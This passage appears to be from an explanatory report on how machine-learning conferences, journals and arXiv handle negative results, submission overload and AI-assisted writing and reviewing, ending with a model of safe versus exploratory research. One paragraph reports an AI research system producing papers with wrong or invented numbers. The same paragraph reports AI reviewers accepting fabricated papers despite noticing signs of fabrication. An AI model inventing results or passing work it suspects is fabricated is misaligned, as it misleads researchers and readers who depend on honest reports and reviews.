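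The high bar for negative results may still discourage students. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that young researchers hesitate to report negative results because they expect a paper without a state-of-the-art score to be rejected. It adds that a convincing negative result often takes stronger controls and more careful reasoning than a small improvement does. A student who reports one would often do more work for a type of paper that NeurIPS has promised to judge more strictly.

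The safest choice might be to submit the house to the Evaluations and Datasets track as a benchmark. The student wouldn't have to beat existing results or claim to have changed the field, but would have to document the environment well enough for others to run it.

The NeurIPS newsletter for October 2026, the month after decisions were due, contains no acceptance figures for the main track or for any of the five types. Figures by type would show whether authors used the two categories that look new and how high the bar for acceptance was, but not whether anybody chose a different problem because of those categories. Any such effect would take several years to appear, since students had already started the projects they submitted in May.

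### Journals that do not rank significance

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that began publishing in 2022, goes further than any of these changes. It asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested in them. A paper doesn't have to be more important than others, and the journal has no fixed number of places. It also accepts submissions year-round.

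TMLR authors can miss out on a conference audience, so NeurIPS includes some journal papers in its poster sessions. NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 for that year's meeting, of which 64 came from TMLR, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and eight from the *Annals of Statistics*. The route is still small compared with the main track, which in 2025 accepted about 80 papers for every TMLR paper on the 2026 list.

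At TMLR, a student working on a problem that has no benchmark doesn't have to convince reviewers that the problem is important, which is the hardest part of getting such a paper accepted. If reviewers agree that the definition is clear and the experiment supports the paper's claims, doubts about the problem's importance shouldn't lead to rejection, as long as some readers would be interested. It is unclear how much the paper would then help the student get a job, because there seems to be no study of how hiring committees weigh TMLR papers.

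Review rules also cannot shorten a project. In the four-year plan, the student working on unmeasured problems was well behind even with equal chances of acceptance, because each project took eight months longer.

### Papers and reviews written with AI

AI tools could shorten that time. If they halved the length of every project in the plan and acceptance rates stayed the same, the student working on unmeasured problems would have a 74 per cent chance of two papers. But the tools also let everyone else write more papers, which conferences and archives are struggling to process.

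The Insider (2026) reports that arXiv, the archive where most machine learning researchers post their papers, received 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. Its AI section had grown more than sixfold. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month, and a joint paper counts only towards the uploader's total. It calls the rule temporary. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submits many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

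Conference reviewers face a similar load. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, or about four per reviewer. It accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4 per cent. Authors withdrew about 5,000 others before a decision.

In 2026, NeurIPS banned reviewers on its Evaluations and Datasets track from using language models. On the main track, it ran an experiment with approved AI help inside its reviewing website, partly to learn how such help affects reviews.

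*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes several experiments that explain the caution. One group tested Sakana's AI Scientist, a system that runs a research project and writes it up. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven papers it produced contained wrong or invented numbers. In another study, programs wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of them. Some reviewers noticed signs of fabrication but still gave a passing score.

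AI reviewing could also be bad for unusual research even if every paper were honest. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which language models paid more attention than human experts to technical validity and less to novelty. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human assessors were more likely to choose proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. Originality is the main strength of a paper on an unmeasured problem. However, the second study concerned grants, and newer models may judge novelty better than GPT-4o.

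#### A model of hurried reviewing

These experiments are background to the paper, whose own findings come from a mathematical model of safe and exploratory work under hurried and careful reviewing. Liu and colleagues chose illustrative values and did not estimate any part of the model from conference records. They calculated how the two groups would respond to each other over time, then checked which results held when they changed the assumptions.

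In the main example, an accepted paper earns its author 1 point. Writing a safe paper subtracts 0.1 points and an exploratory one 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45 per cent of safe papers and 65 per cent of exploratory ones, and hurried reviewers do the reverse. If all reviewers are careful, an exploratory paper yields an average of 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 points and a safe one 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. Safe work becomes the better choice once more than a quarter of reviews are hurried. Reviewers prefer to hurry once more than half of authors write safe papers.

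Liu and colleagues tried 1,681 combinations of starting shares, and 532 of them ended with careful reviewing and exploratory work. Authors get 65 per cent of their papers accepted in both extremes, so counting publications would show no difference. The hurried community's output is worth 40 per cent less because Liu and colleagues assume that a safe paper has 60 per cent of the scientific value of an exploratory one. When they assumed instead that safe papers were worth 20 per cent more, the hurried community's output was worth more.

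If researchers can write two safe papers in the time one exploratory paper takes, the reward for safe work is 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, against 0.45 for exploratory work, even when every reviewer is careful. Researchers therefore abandon exploration before reviewing has deteriorated. The effect of AI tools depends largely on which kind of work they speed up more. They would pull students away from unmeasured problems if they mainly produce further variations on existing benchmarks, but might not if they help equally with building new tests.

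Liu and colleagues also calculated that, with their numbers, guaranteeing careful assessment to more than three quarters of submissions would be enough to escape the hurried extreme. At a conference of ICLR's size, that would be more than 14,600 papers, and they assume that the extra reviewing doesn't come from the same volunteers. Paying reviewers to be careful also works in their model if the reward is large enough. A temporary reward can have a lasting effect, but only if it continues until careful reviewing and exploratory work sustain each other.

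Liu and colleagues sketch some more radical reforms, which their simulations did not test. In one, AI programs would check a paper's separate claims and argue about the weak points, while human volunteers settled the disputes and inspected a random sample of the other claims. In another, conferences would reward people for confirming or refuting published claims, and a forecasting market would indicate which claims most needed checking. Such a market works only for claims that somebody can test fairly soon. Liu and colleagues would leave many conceptual contributions to expert judgement, and they recommend that anyone running a trial check whether easily tested, incremental claims are crowding out difficult questions.
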